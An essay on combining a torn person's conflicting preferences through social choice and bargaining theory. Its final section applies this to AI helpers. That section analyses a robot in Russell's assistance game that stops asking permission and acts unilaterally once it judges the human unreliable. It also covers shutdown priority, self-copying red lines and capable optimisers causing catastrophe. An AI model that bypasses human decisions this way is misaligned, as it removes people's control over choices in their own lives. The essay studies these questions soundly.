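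The unanimity model is closely related to Arrow's theorem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that if we keep Arrow's other conditions but allow indifference to be intransitive, there is always some group of voters who each hold a veto. The collective ranking places X above Y whenever they all prefer X, and never places Y above X if any one of them prefers X. The unanimity model gives every part a veto, and treats a deadlock as a gap in preference instead of as indifference.

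Vetoes prevent cycles if every part can compare every pair of lives. But many of the parts we have evidence for, such as a craving that doesn't distinguish peace from nuclear war, have much narrower concerns. Suppose ambition prefers P to Q and R to S, attachment prefers Q to R and S to P, and neither has a view about any other pair. No part objects to any of these four preferences, so Harriet prefers P to Q, Q to R, R to S and S to P, which is a cycle again.

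Binder studies people whose values leave gaps of this kind. She proves that cycles can arise with as few as two values once there are more than three options. She also finds that, under a slight change to Arrow's conditions, one value determines even the gaps, so the person can't compare two options if they are incomparable by that value. She avoids cycles by requiring the values to overlap in a certain way, but Harriet's might not.

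### The committee that stays put

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, defends incomplete preferences as a good model of real systems. He begins with someone who prefers whichever pizza they are already eating, pepperoni or mushroom. This person isn't indifferent, since an indifferent person would swap either way for nothing. But nobody can exploit them either, because they never pay for a series of swaps that leaves them with the pizza they started with.

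Such a person behaves like a committee of two whose members must both agree to any change. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, or a one-topping pizza for one with both, but it won't trade one topping for the other. Wentworth argues that a committee with enough members can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as those preferences never run in a circle.

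He thinks this helps explain why people's choices depend so much on their past. A market can reach the same prices by different routes, but the route affects which traders are rich, and so what the market as a whole will buy. He suggests that a person may similarly be a set of subagents in constant negotiation.

Which life Harriet ends up in depends heavily on which one she starts in. If she is living Life A, ambition vetoes a move to C, and if she is living Life C, attachment vetoes a move to A. From Life D she will accept C but refuse A and B, even though she would have stayed in A if someone had put her there.

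One of Wentworth's readers asked what the pizza eater does when offered pepperoni or mushroom while holding neither. Wentworth replied that the preferences alone don't determine this, and that it depends on internal structure they leave out. This limitation is serious here because someone watching Russell's two films is not yet living either life, so "keep what you have" doesn't help her choose.

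Another reader argued that Harriet's behaviour comes entirely from the requirement of unanimity, not from the subagents. If a part that doesn't get its way can sabotage the rest of the mind, for instance, Harriet will behave quite differently. In an example the reader takes from Andrew Critch, a person who wants both work and friendship but gets only work burns out and ends up with neither. Wentworth largely agreed that the rule by which the subagents interact matters more than the subagents themselves. His result also shows only that a committee *could* produce certain behaviour, and a single person who hadn't made up her mind could produce it too.

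### A deal between the parts

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee, after Nate Soares persuaded him that a committee with vetoes misses opportunities. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument. Two friends share a pizza, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The first likes anchovy best of the three, and the second likes it least. If they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, the second friend refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni, the first refuses. If they accepted both trades, they could get from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both want.

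Harriet's lives D, A and C have the same structure. Both subsystems prefer C to D, but they disagree about A. Suppose that chance will put her in A or D with equal probability, and then give her one opportunity to change. In D, she can move to A. In A, she can move to C. With vetoes, she refuses both offers, and the subsystems can expect these average scores:

ambition: (10 + 4)/2 = 7, attachment: (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

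Now suppose that they agree beforehand to accept both offers. If she starts in D she ends in A, and if she starts in A she ends in C, so the averages are

ambition: (10 + 6)/2 = 8, attachment: (0 + 6)/2 = 3.

Both subsystems do better, and we didn't have to compare one's points with the other's. Harriet is as likely to end up in A as before, but the agreement has replaced D with C.

But if Harriet has an 80 percent chance of starting in A, ambition expects 8.8 with vetoes and only 6.8 if it always gives way, so it would refuse the deal. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If Harriet always moves to A when she starts in D, but moves to C only a quarter of the time when she starts in A, she still has an 80 percent chance of ending in A, and the other 20 percent of the time she ends in C instead of D. Ambition then expects 9.2 instead of 8.8, and attachment expects 1.2 instead of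 0.8.

They conclude that a group with preferences like these has a reason to keep making agreements until it behaves as if it had one utility function. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof, and list several gaps. One is that the parts may disagree about which offers are likely, in which case no lottery may look attractive to both. Another is that the parts in the model ignore the future when they trade, though they think carefully about it when they make the agreement.

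Enforcement seems a bigger problem for a person than for companies, which can sign contracts. Once chance has put Harriet in Life A, her ambition has everything it wants, but the agreement requires it to accept a 6, so something has to hold it to its promise. Schelling's examples show that people can sometimes arrange this, for instance by handing over their car keys, but it is much harder to give someone else control of a career.

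The argument also doesn't help Harriet with the choice that first troubled her. It depends on D, a life that both subsystems want to escape. If only A, B and C are available, she has no preference between any two of them under the unanimity model, and no deal would make both subsystems better off. By Wentworth and Lorell's definition, she then already counts as having a utility function, but it gives all three lives the same number and so doesn't help her choose between them. Where a deal is possible, there may be several, some better for ambition and some better for attachment, and the parts would have to bargain over them.

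### Disappointment, gaps and circles

None of these difficulties would arise if one available life gave every part of Harriet everything it wanted. No part would object to that life and no majority would prefer another, so Harriet would have a best life.

But people who can't satisfy all their preferences may still be able to rank the lives open to them. Some give up careers to look after a sick parent, miss the work for years and never doubt that they chose the life they preferred. Harriet is worse off if she has only the unanimity model to guide her. She knows that C is better than D, but the best life is undefined. If she chooses by majority between the city, home and the sea, she has a definite preference about every pair and still has no best life.

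These cases would look different to someone who showed her Russell's films. If she merely has to disappoint one part of herself, she will answer, perhaps with regret. If her ranking has a gap, she won't be able to answer, or a small change in the question could reverse her answer. If her preferences form a circle, she may answer at once and with complete confidence. Nobody could discover the circle from two films, because a circle requires at least three lives.

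## How could the parts' preferences be combined?

As long as each of her parts can veto any move, Harriet has no preference between lives A, B and C. To choose one, she needs a way to decide how much satisfaction for one part makes up for a loss to the other. The simplest method is to give each part a weight, multiply its scores by that weight and add up the results.

Ambition and attachment gave Life A scores of 10 and 0, Life B 0 and 10, Life C 6 and 6, and Life D 4 and 4. With equal weights, C wins with 12 points, to 10 each for A and B. If we triple ambition's weight, A wins with 30 points to C's 24. A and C tie when ambition counts one and a half times as much as attachment, and A wins when it counts more than that.

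### Harsanyi's planner

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 imagined a planner ranking options for a whole society. His theorem has three conditions:

- Each individual's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The planner's preferences meet them too.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

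It follows that the planner's utility for any option x is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

U(x) = c + w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but others have repaired it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a proof whose main step we can follow with Harriet's four lives. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 on average to ambition and 5 to attachment. A coin toss between C and D is also worth 5 to each. Both parts are indifferent between the two tosses, so Harriet, who now plays the planner, must be indifferent too. Her own utilities must therefore satisfy

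U(A) + U(B) = U(C) + U(D).

Suppose she gives A a 9, B a 7 and D a 5. Then C has to get 11, and the only weighted sum that fits all four numbers is 1.6 times ambition's score, plus 1.4 times attachment's, minus 7. If we also require her to prefer anything that one part prefers and the other doesn't oppose, both weights must be positive.

We got the weights of 1.6 and 1.4 from Harriet's overall preferences, and different preferences would have given different weights. As Peitler and Schlag note, Harsanyi didn't identify the weights. This is less of a problem for a society, because we can ask what an impartial planner ought to prefer. But when the individuals are Harriet's subsystems, the planner is Harriet, and her overall preference is what we were trying to find.

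Her parts may also fail to meet the first condition, since a craving that concerns only the next hour has no settled attitude to lotteries over whole lives. And the theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. In the 1990s, Philippe Mongin showed that if individuals disagree about both the probabilities and what they want, a planner generally can't both maximise expected utility and respect unanimous preferences. The parts of one mind could easily disagree in this way. Ambition might favour opening a restaurant in the capital because it expects success, while attachment agrees because it expects Harriet to fail within a year and come home. At least one of them is wrong about what will happen, so their agreement is a poor reason for her to go.

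The usual objection to trading one person's loss for another's gain is weaker here, because the same person, Harriet, loses the restaurant and sees her parents.

### Equal weights in what units?

The units of the parts' scores are arbitrary, as they are for Pettigrew's selves. Tripling a part's scores has the same effect as tripling its weight, so "equal weights" means nothing until we have matched the units.

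One way to match them is to scale each part by its range, giving its worst life 0 and its best life 1. In Harriet's case this only divides every score by 10, so C still wins. But suppose she could also lead Life E, in which she borrows from a gangster to open a restaurant, it fails, and he murders her parents. Life E scores 0 for ambition and −30 for attachment. Attachment's range grows from 10 points to 40, so the difference between seeing her family every day and missing both funerals shrinks from 1 to 0.25. Life A now scores 1.75 and C scores 1.5, so adding a life that neither part would choose changes the best choice from C to A.

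When only two lives are on offer, the method also reduces to counting votes, because every part that has a preference gives one life 1 and the other 0, however mild the preference is. If Harriet watched Russell's films two at a time and rescaled her parts' scores for each pair, her preferences would again run in a circle among city, home and sea.

Peitler and Schlag illustrate a problem with voting by imagining five children in a kindergarten. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a curable illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth lives. The first option wins four votes to one. To see what is wrong, we have to consider outcomes that aren't on offer, such as one of the other four dying, because they show how little a single toy matters to a child.

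They therefore describe two versions of range scaling, one that scales each individual over the available options and one that scales over everything possible in the setting. Each version keeps most of Arrow's conditions and weakens one of the rules about which information may count. The second would handle the kindergarten case, but the gangster would then affect Harriet's choice even if she never meets one. She would also have to decide which conceivable lives to include. Peitler and Schlag call such a decision a normative judgment, and warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

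Peitler and Schlag also apply range scaling to a person's selves at different times, whose preferences Pettigrew combined using weights he chose himself. Suppose Harriet will live for three more years, that each year's self cares equally about the present and the future and not at all about the past, and that satisfaction is proportional to spending. Money spent in the third year then satisfies all three selves, while money spent in the first satisfies only one. Range scaling gives the third year three times the weight of the first, so Harriet should save everything until the third year. This advice depends heavily on the selves' indifference to the past, and Peitler and Schlag leave open whether that indifference is plausible.

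We could instead scale by variance, which measures how widely a part's scores spread around their average. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have defended this method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Under this method, a single extreme life matters less if there are many ordinary ones. With one version of each life, including E, variance scaling chooses A, as range scaling does. But if we list twenty versions of each of the first four lives, with the restaurant or café on a different street in each, and still only one version of E, variance scaling chooses C again.

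That result is better, but we got it by listing more streets. To use variance, we have to say how many lives of each kind there are, or how likely each is, and Harriet's parts have no opinion about that.

### What if they don't agree?

Nash bargaining avoids the problem of units. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the option with the highest value of

(a − d₁) × (b − d₂),

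where *a* and *b* are their utilities from the option, and *d₁* and *d₂* are what they would get if they reached no agreement. They consider only options at least as good for both as having no agreement. Trebling ambition's numbers trebles every product, so the order stays the same.

Suppose both of Harriet's parts would get 0 without an agreement. The product is then 36 for C, 16 for D, and 0 for A and B, so C wins. But suppose instead that until the parts agree, she carries on running two restaurants abroad, which scores 8 for ambition and 0 for attachment. Moving to C would then lower ambition's score. If the parts can agree on a lottery, Nash's method gives a 75 percent chance of A and a 25 percent chance of C, for an average of 9 for ambition and 1.5 for attachment.

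If a worker and an employer can't agree, it's fairly clear that one will look for another job and the other for another worker. If the parts of Harriet's mind can't agree, almost anything could happen. She might stay where she is, switch plans every few months, or lie awake until she is too tired to do either job. A part that causes panic whenever she thinks about leaving home has a strong bargaining position, even if it has never planned anything. Nash's method would therefore give that part a better deal, and it's hard to see why Harriet should accept the result as what is best for her.

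Peitler and Schlag raise a more technical objection. If only A and B are available, a coin toss between them is worth 5 to each part. The product is 25, compared with 0 for either life, so Nash's method ranks the toss above both. Nobody who maximises expected utility can rank it there, because the value of the toss is halfway between the values of the two lives. With two people, one can defend the toss as fairer than giving everything to one of them. This defence is weaker for Harriet, who must end up living either A or B. Once the coin has landed, she will also have the same reason to toss it again.

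### Is comparison easier inside one brain?

Adding the parts' preferences would be much easier to defend if we could find out how strong they really are, instead of choosing a scale for them. Philosophers have debated this question for separate people. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish *level* comparisons, of how well off two people are, from *unit* comparisons, of how much one person gains and another loses. We make a unit comparison when we judge that a child gains more from a mosquito net than a donor loses by giving five dollars for it. Weighted sums require only unit comparisons.

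Greaves and Lederman think such comparisons are obviously sometimes true, but hard to explain if a person's good consists in getting what they prefer. Each person has their own ranking, and nothing in two people's rankings links the units of one to those of the other.

Harsanyi tried to compare different people's preferences by using *extended preferences*, which are preferences about being a particular person with that person's tastes. Suppose Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Someone might prefer being Makena eating meat, with her tastes, to being Laurence eating fish, with his. A ranking of such options would compare the two diners directly. Greaves and Lederman think these preferences make sense, but that a theory built on them has three bad options. It can override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons undefined, or rely on a strange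 account of how preferences make one life better than another.

Harriet can feel both ambition and attachment, so she doesn't have to imagine being someone else. Greaves and Lederman note that people who identify well-being with pleasure can compare individuals by the similarity of their brain states. This comparison should work even better within one brain.

But it only compares feelings. Suppose that in Life A, Harriet's parents are desperately lonely and always tell her on the phone that they are fine. Attachment's preference goes unsatisfied, but Harriet never feels anything about it. Even when she feels something, different measures of strength can favour different parts. A craving for cigarettes might take up far more of her attention than her love for her parents, although she would give up smoking for them without hesitation. We'd have to say whether to measure strength by attention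 or by what she would give up.

There may be nothing to measure in some cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises utility functions for neglecting the possibility that human values are incommensurable. If ambition and attachment have no common measure, a more accurate brain scan won't find one. Comparison within one brain is probably easier for pleasures and pains, and for small gains and losses that a person trades off every week. That is much less clear for two ways of living that Harriet has never had to trade off against each other.

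### Wanting to want

Another approach gives priority to some preferences because of their role in the person's mind, whatever their strength. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished *first-order* desires, such as wanting a drug, from *second-order* desires, which are about one's own desires. He contrasted two addicts. One wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that this addict can meaningfully say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". Frankfurt calls the other addict a *wanton*, because he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a wanton can still have contradictory desires, such as wanting the drug and wanting to avoid it.

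This helps with Harriet's cigarettes. If she wants her concern for her lungs to override her craving, we have a reason to favor that concern, whichever desire is stronger at eleven o'clock. It could also help with her career, since she might notice how much she cares about reviews and wish she cared more about her family. Frankfurt (2005) thinks human beings are probably unique in being able to step back from their feelings like this, and to want to stay the sort of person they are or become different.

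However, this wish leaves open how far she should go. If attachment gets absolute priority, she ends up in Life B, washing dishes in her aunt's café, which may be much more than she meant. If she should only lean towards attachment a little, we need to know how much, which means choosing weights again.

It also isn't obvious why the second-order wish should have any authority. Harriet might suspect that it is just guilt and wish she didn't have it. That would be a third-order desire, which she could also doubt. Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Gary Watson's 1975 objection that simply refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. Frankfurt later admitted that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". He then suggested that the series ends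 when a person is satisfied, meaning that she has no urge to change what she wants any further. This fits someone whose conflict is over, but Harriet is still in conflict.

### A dispute about the rules

Watson's objection applies to much more than second-order desires. Whatever rule Harriet uses to settle the conflict, her parts can disagree about the rule.

Suppose ambition favours trebling its own weight and attachment favours equal weights. Harriet could compromise by counting ambition twice. Life A would then beat C by 20 points to 18, so attachment has a reason to object. It could also object that ambition would have gained even more by asking for a weight of nine. The parts could bargain over the weights instead, but they may disagree about whether to bargain. If they scale by range, attachment has a reason to leave the gangster off the list and ambition has a reason to keep him on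 it.

The *regress objection* is that every rule for resolving a conflict seems to need another rule to justify it. This wouldn't matter much if the parts agreed on a rule at some stage, because nobody has to justify a rule to someone who already accepts it. Committees often agree on a procedure before they vote, but usually when they don't know what the outcome will be. Harriet's parts have seen the four lives and can work out which one each rule selects, so they have the same reasons to disagree about the rules as about the lives.

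Harriet could appeal to the preferences she would endorse after reflection, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that these conditions are themselves *meta-preferences*, preferences about which preferences to have or follow. Some people feel that their true preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives. If Harriet thinks she knows best what she wants when she is laughing with her sister, she has no obvious reason to defer to what she would want after a month of quiet reflection.

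Franklin and colleagues also say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. That seems right. If Harriet mildly wishes she were less sentimental, that wish hardly outweighs her love for her parents. But this means a preference can't take priority just because it is about other preferences.

### Extra votes for pleasure

In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) suggests giving extra weight to the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and suffering. He describes a decision as an election among neurons and larger subsystems. If 55 percent vote to stay up and answer a comment online and 45 percent vote to go to sleep, the person stays up, but the preference is weak. When someone's hand is in scalding water, far more neurons vote, and nearly all vote the same way.

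He thinks that in ordinary cases it makes little difference whether we count the votes separately or only the net result. The choice matters if we give some voters more weight. Suppose that 20 of the 45 votes for sleep come from hedonic subsystems and none of the 55 votes for staying up do. If we count hedonic votes twice, sleep wins by 65 to 55, although the person stays up.

Tomasik looks beyond the election's result because the election can go wrong. He imagines an artificial mind in which a fault reverses the emotional centre's message on its way to the centre that controls action. The mind would then pursue whatever made it suffer. If we went only by its choices, we would conclude that it wanted to suffer, which would clearly be a mistake.

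The example is convincing because we know about the fault. Harriet's ambition might often override her comfort without any fault. Tomasik allows that we might side with a non-hedonic subsystem that overrides the hedonic ones, depending on whether it seems to be a genuine member of the electorate or more like "voter fraud". But counting the votes can't show which it is. Ambition could also reasonably dispute the rule that gives comfort two votes, so the regress objection applies here too.

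Tomasik worries about what he calls *neural authoritarianism*. Suppose someone's neurons would on balance accept a kick in the knee for a trip to an amusement park, but the person refuses. His intuition is that we shouldn't kick them. He adds that our guesses about other people's neurons could easily be less accurate than their own introspection, and that anyone with the power to overrule people in this way might abuse it. He leans towards satisfying people's idealised preferences, but admits that different ways of idealising them may give very different results.

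### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences, has made the most detailed proposal for combining them. He describes it in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He starts with the small mental models that people use when they think about what they want. Someone going to the cinema may prefer to take a friend. Their model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else. Armstrong calls a preference within such a model a *partial preference*.

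The procedure first identifies these partial preferences and how strong they are. It then extends them to situations the person hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and combines them into one utility function. It adds preferences about the world together. Armstrong thinks this deals with most contradictions, because very few of a person's preferences are exact opposites. He treats preferences about one's own identity as more fragile, so he combines them in a way that avoids losing too much on any one.

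Harriet's choice of career could depend on this distinction. Suppose her partial preferences give ambition three times the weight of attachment. If both are preferences about the world, we add them, and Life A beats C by 30 to 24. If they are preferences about what sort of person to be, we might use an extreme version of Armstrong's second method and judge each life by its lower weighted score. Life A then gets 0 and C gets 6, so C wins. Wanting to be a good daughter and wanting one's parents to have company are closely connected, so it would be strange if the choice of career depended on which of them we wrote down.

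Meta-preferences can then change the weights. A weak wish to care less about success might reduce the weight of Harriet's ambition from three to two, and A would still win by 20 to 18. A strong wish might reduce it to one, and C would win by 12 to 10. This fits the view of Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, that meta-preferences should have influence but not always prevail.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says he doesn't want to wait for *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all fit together. A person who cared about almost nothing would reach it easily. Armstrong would rather have a messy result that keeps as many of a person's actual preferences as possible.

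He answers the regress objection with default rules, which apply if Harriet has no strong view about how to combine her preferences. If she does have one, she can override many of them. Her views about the procedure can change how it treats her other preferences, as long as those views come in an order and don't refer to one another in a circle. A wish to reject any utility function that a machine worked out for her would be harder to handle. Precautions in the design ensure that the process reaches an answer.

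So the regress stops at rules that Armstrong chose. He is open about this, and presents the utility function as something we construct, because he doesn't think there is already one in Harriet's head. That is more honest than claiming to have found her true preferences. It also means that two designers with different defaults could give her different lives, and each could say they had respected all her partial preferences.

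### Changing the parts

Perhaps Harriet could avoid combining the preferences by taking a pill that removes one of the parts. Only the other part's preferences would then be left, so the best life would be A if the pill removed her attachment to her family and B if it removed her ambition. But each part would presumably approve of the pill that removed the other, so consulting them wouldn't settle which pill to take.

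Suppose a gentler treatment, such as therapy, made Harriet care about phone calls almost as much as visits, so that attachment gave Life A a score of 7 and both parts ranked it above C. Before the treatment, attachment would still have a good reason to refuse. Cheap flights could produce the same score, but they would let her see her parents every week, while the therapy would just make her mind less that she didn't.

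We could require every part to consent to any change in itself, but this would protect only the parts that look ahead. A craving for a cigarette in the next hour wouldn't object to a pill that takes effect tomorrow, which helps Harriet if she wants to give up smoking. Grief doesn't plan ahead either, so it wouldn't object to a pill that would end it by morning. But someone whose mother has just died may still be horrified at the offer of such a pill, and nobody should give it to them just because the grief raised no objection.

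This suggests that only the whole person can authorise such a change. Franklin and colleagues think people also have preferences about *how* their preferences change. Harriet might be glad to become less ambitious after years of talking to friends, but appalled if an advertisement she hadn't noticed had the same effect. They cite an argument that learning and deliberately shaping one's own character don't undermine a person's autonomy, but hidden influences do, because she can't understand why she has the resulting preferences. But if Harriet's parts disagree about what sort of person she should become, even a completely open process may need a decision from her that they can't agree on.

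### Who supplies the weights?

Harriet can rule out Life D without any further value judgement if she accepts that there is no reason to choose a life that is worse for both parts. Harsanyi's conditions limit the form her overall ranking can take, but they leave the weights open. To choose between A, B and C, she has to make judgements that her parts don't supply. With range or variance scaling, she has to judge which lives belong on the list and how to count them. With Nash bargaining, she needs fewer assumptions about units, but she has to accept that a part deserves more because it does better in a stalemate. Frankfurt's approach requires a judgement about the authority of second-order desires, Tomasik's about the importance of feelings, and Armstrong's about the right defaults.

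The exception is a conflict in which the parts already accept the same rule, or in which every rule they would consider picks the same life. Harriet's conflict doesn't qualify, because a modest change in the weights switches the result from a restaurant near home to three continents. She can still make the judgement herself. She might decide that she wants life C, stop reopening the question, and eventually no longer feel torn. Anyone else who sets the weights for her is deciding how she should live, even if every number they use came from her brain.

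## Can a helper still avoid disaster for a divided person?

A machine that helps Harriet may not need to set any weights if its main job is to keep her out of lives that every part of her would hate. Russell makes a similar point about moral dilemmas in a passage from *Human Compatible* that Gardels reprints. He writes that a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, and that the survival of the human race isn't a dilemma. Machines could resolve most dilemmas "the wrong way (whatever that is)" without causing a catastrophe.

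Russell is discussing moral questions there, not divided minds. Slides from one of his talks, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), do list Daniel Kahneman's "two selves" among the complications of real people. One self lives through an experience, and the other remembers it and makes the decisions. It is a further step to claim that a helper can protect someone from catastrophe even if her parts want incompatible things and no life would fully satisfy them all. We can test that claim on Harriet without relying on Russell's authority.

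### The bottom of both lists

Suppose Harriet could end up not only in lives A to D but also in Life X, where a war kills most of the people she knows and leaves her disabled and destitute. Ambition and attachment both score it at −100. In the unanimity model, where every part has a veto, she prefers every other life to X, and she prefers C to D. A helper can therefore rule out X and D, but it can't choose between A, B and C.

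The helper can rule out X without knowing how strong either part is. Whatever weights it uses, X has a weighted average of −100, and every other option has an average of at least 0. Stretching one part's scale wouldn't change this, because X would still be at the bottom of both lists. A helper with the wrong weights might steer Harriet to her aunt's café when the good restaurant would have been better, but it would still keep her out of the war.

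The helper's task looks much easier if it only has to avoid disaster, because it then needs to know only what people prefer least. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell's approach depends on robots understanding what people truly prefer, which people have long been trying to work out themselves.

Russell recommends something similar for regulation in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). He thinks "safe" is too vague for anyone to prove a system is safe. But some behaviour is obviously unsafe, such as a system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers, and he wants developers to show that their systems won't cross these "red lines". We can draw a red line above X without ranking the lives above it.

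### When one part likes the disaster

Suppose there is a Life F in which Harriet builds the largest restaurant chain in the country with money from a gangster, who murders her family. Ambition gives it 12 and attachment gives it −100. Unanimity can't rule out F, because ambition prefers it to every other life.

The helper could still rule out F with a rough idea of the weights. Moving from A to F raises ambition's score by 2 points and lowers attachment's by 100, so F beats A only if ambition counts more than 50 times as much as attachment. The choice between A and C depends on whether ambition counts more than one and a half times as much. A helper that is sure ambition counts less than 50 times as much can therefore exclude F and leave the rest to Harriet. But the figure of 50 depends on the two scales, so the helper needs at least a very rough comparison between the parts.

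A helper could instead give each part a veto over whatever it counts as a disaster. That rules out F, but a part that fears leaving home might also veto the city, the ship and the next town. Tomasik discusses preferences against suffering that seem to be infinitely strong. If a part of Harriet would give up anything to avoid a certain kind of pain, her other parts could not outvote it at any finite weight, and a veto might rule out every life with any chance of that pain. Rough limits on the weights seem better because they don't let the most frightened part decide what counts as a disaster.

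In his Future of Life Institute slides, Russell suggests giving no weight to sadism or envy when a robot serves many people. A helper could treat a vengeful part of Harriet the same way. This wouldn't exclude F, though, because her ambitious part is indifferent to her family's deaths rather than wanting them.

### A three percent chance

Most choices make a disaster more or less likely, without making it certain or impossible. Suppose Harriet is living Life D, which scores 4 for each part, and can move to Life G, which scores 10 for ambition and 5 for attachment. The move carries a small risk of ending in X instead.

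| Risk of X | Ambition expects | Attachment expects | Who accepts the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 4.48 | Both |
| 3% | 6.70 | 1.85 | Ambition only |
| 6% | 3.40 | −1.30 | Neither |

Ambition accepts any risk below about 5.5 percent, and attachment any risk below about 1 percent. When the risk is between those figures, ambition accepts the move and attachment rejects it, even though both agree that X is the worst life by far. The helper must then weigh one part against the other again.

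We could tell the helper to put avoiding X before everything else. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use this kind of priority for a different problem, getting a machine to shut down when told to. They show that a machine can be useful and still shut down when told to if the instruction has *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of success at its other tasks can outweigh it.

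This is plausible for an instruction, because the machine can obey it and then get on with its work. It is much less plausible for a disaster whose probability never reaches zero. If avoiding X had lexical priority, Harriet would have to give up both her restaurant and her family to reduce the chance of X by one in a billion, and both parts of her would object. A limit on the acceptable risk, such as one in ten thousand a year, would be more sensible, but somebody has to choose it, and ambition and attachment would choose different limits.

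### Doing nothing

A cautious helper might prevent X and otherwise leave Harriet's life as it is. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe a strict rule of this kind, which Carroll and colleagues introduced for people whose preferences change. A machine may follow a course of action only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that a machine following the rule would often do nothing.

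If we apply the rule to Harriet's parts, it favours whichever part is already getting its way, just as vetoes do. It could even permit a disaster. Suppose Harriet has already taken the gangster's money and is on her way to F. Ambition prefers F to any alternative, so the helper isn't allowed to intervene, and her family dies. The argument for ruling out disaster assumed that every part ranks it below the present course, so it fails when the present course is the disaster and one part likes it. Kanwal and Tran similarly accept that comparing a machine's influence with no intervention isn't enough when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence.

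### One wrong number on the railway

So far we have assumed that the helper knows how each part scores every life. A real helper would have to estimate the scores, and being right about nearly all of them may not be enough to avoid disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with a machine that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching a junction, and the switches have four possible settings.

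| Setting | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine is right about three settings out of four, but it chooses the crash. A stricter test of its values could catch this, but the number of settings doubles with each new switch. With twenty switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so even a test that tolerated only one error per million settings could miss a crash. There are vastly more possible lives than settings of twenty switches.

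The example is somewhat unfair because the machine's one error is as bad as it could be. Random errors would usually be harmless. But a helper that looks for the life with the highest score will pick out any disaster it has scored too highly, even if such errors are rare. Searching more lives makes it more likely to find one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result for machines that pursue a fixed objective in a complex environment. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, while an extremely capable machine tends to cause a catastrophe. Limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Harriet's helper might therefore do better to compare a few dozen careers that people like her have had than to search every physically possible life.

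Armstrong recommends similar caution in his Future of Life Institute interview. He thinks that far from ordinary life, where people's preferences aren't well defined, a large loss is more likely than a large gain. He doesn't object to a hugely different future as long as our moral categories still apply in it. Familiar lives can also go badly wrong, but Harriet's parts have much clearer views about them, so the helper is less likely to mistake a disaster for a success.

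### What the assistance game leaves out

Russell himself guards against a mistaken score by making the machine uncertain and letting the person correct it. His assistance game, in which a robot works for a human whose payoffs it doesn't know, shows why the robot would accept correction. In one version, the robot can act immediately, do nothing, or leave the decision to the human, who can let it go ahead or switch it off.

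Suppose a robot could sign a lease on a restaurant in the capital for Harriet. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the lease is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −8. Signing without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks, and Harriet knows what the lease is worth to her, she will approve it only if it is good for her. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot asks.

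People make mistakes, though. If Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth

6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e.

This falls below 2.8 when *e* is more than about 0.35, so the robot then expects to do better by signing the lease without asking her.

In the usual version of the game, Harriet has one payoff function and knows it. Suppose instead that the lease is worth 10 to her ambition and −8 to her attachment. She says yes when the robot asks after a good night in the kitchen, and no when it asks after lunch with her parents. A robot that assumes one payoff function will treat some of these answers as mistakes. If it concludes that she is wrong 40 percent of the time, it will stop asking, and Harriet will lose control of the decision because she is torn about it, which is when she most needs that control.

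Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently when the same options come up again. They conclude that the robot has to allow for gaps in her preferences. They also note that the usual way of training language models creates the same problem, because human raters have to say which of two answers is better even when they can't compare them.

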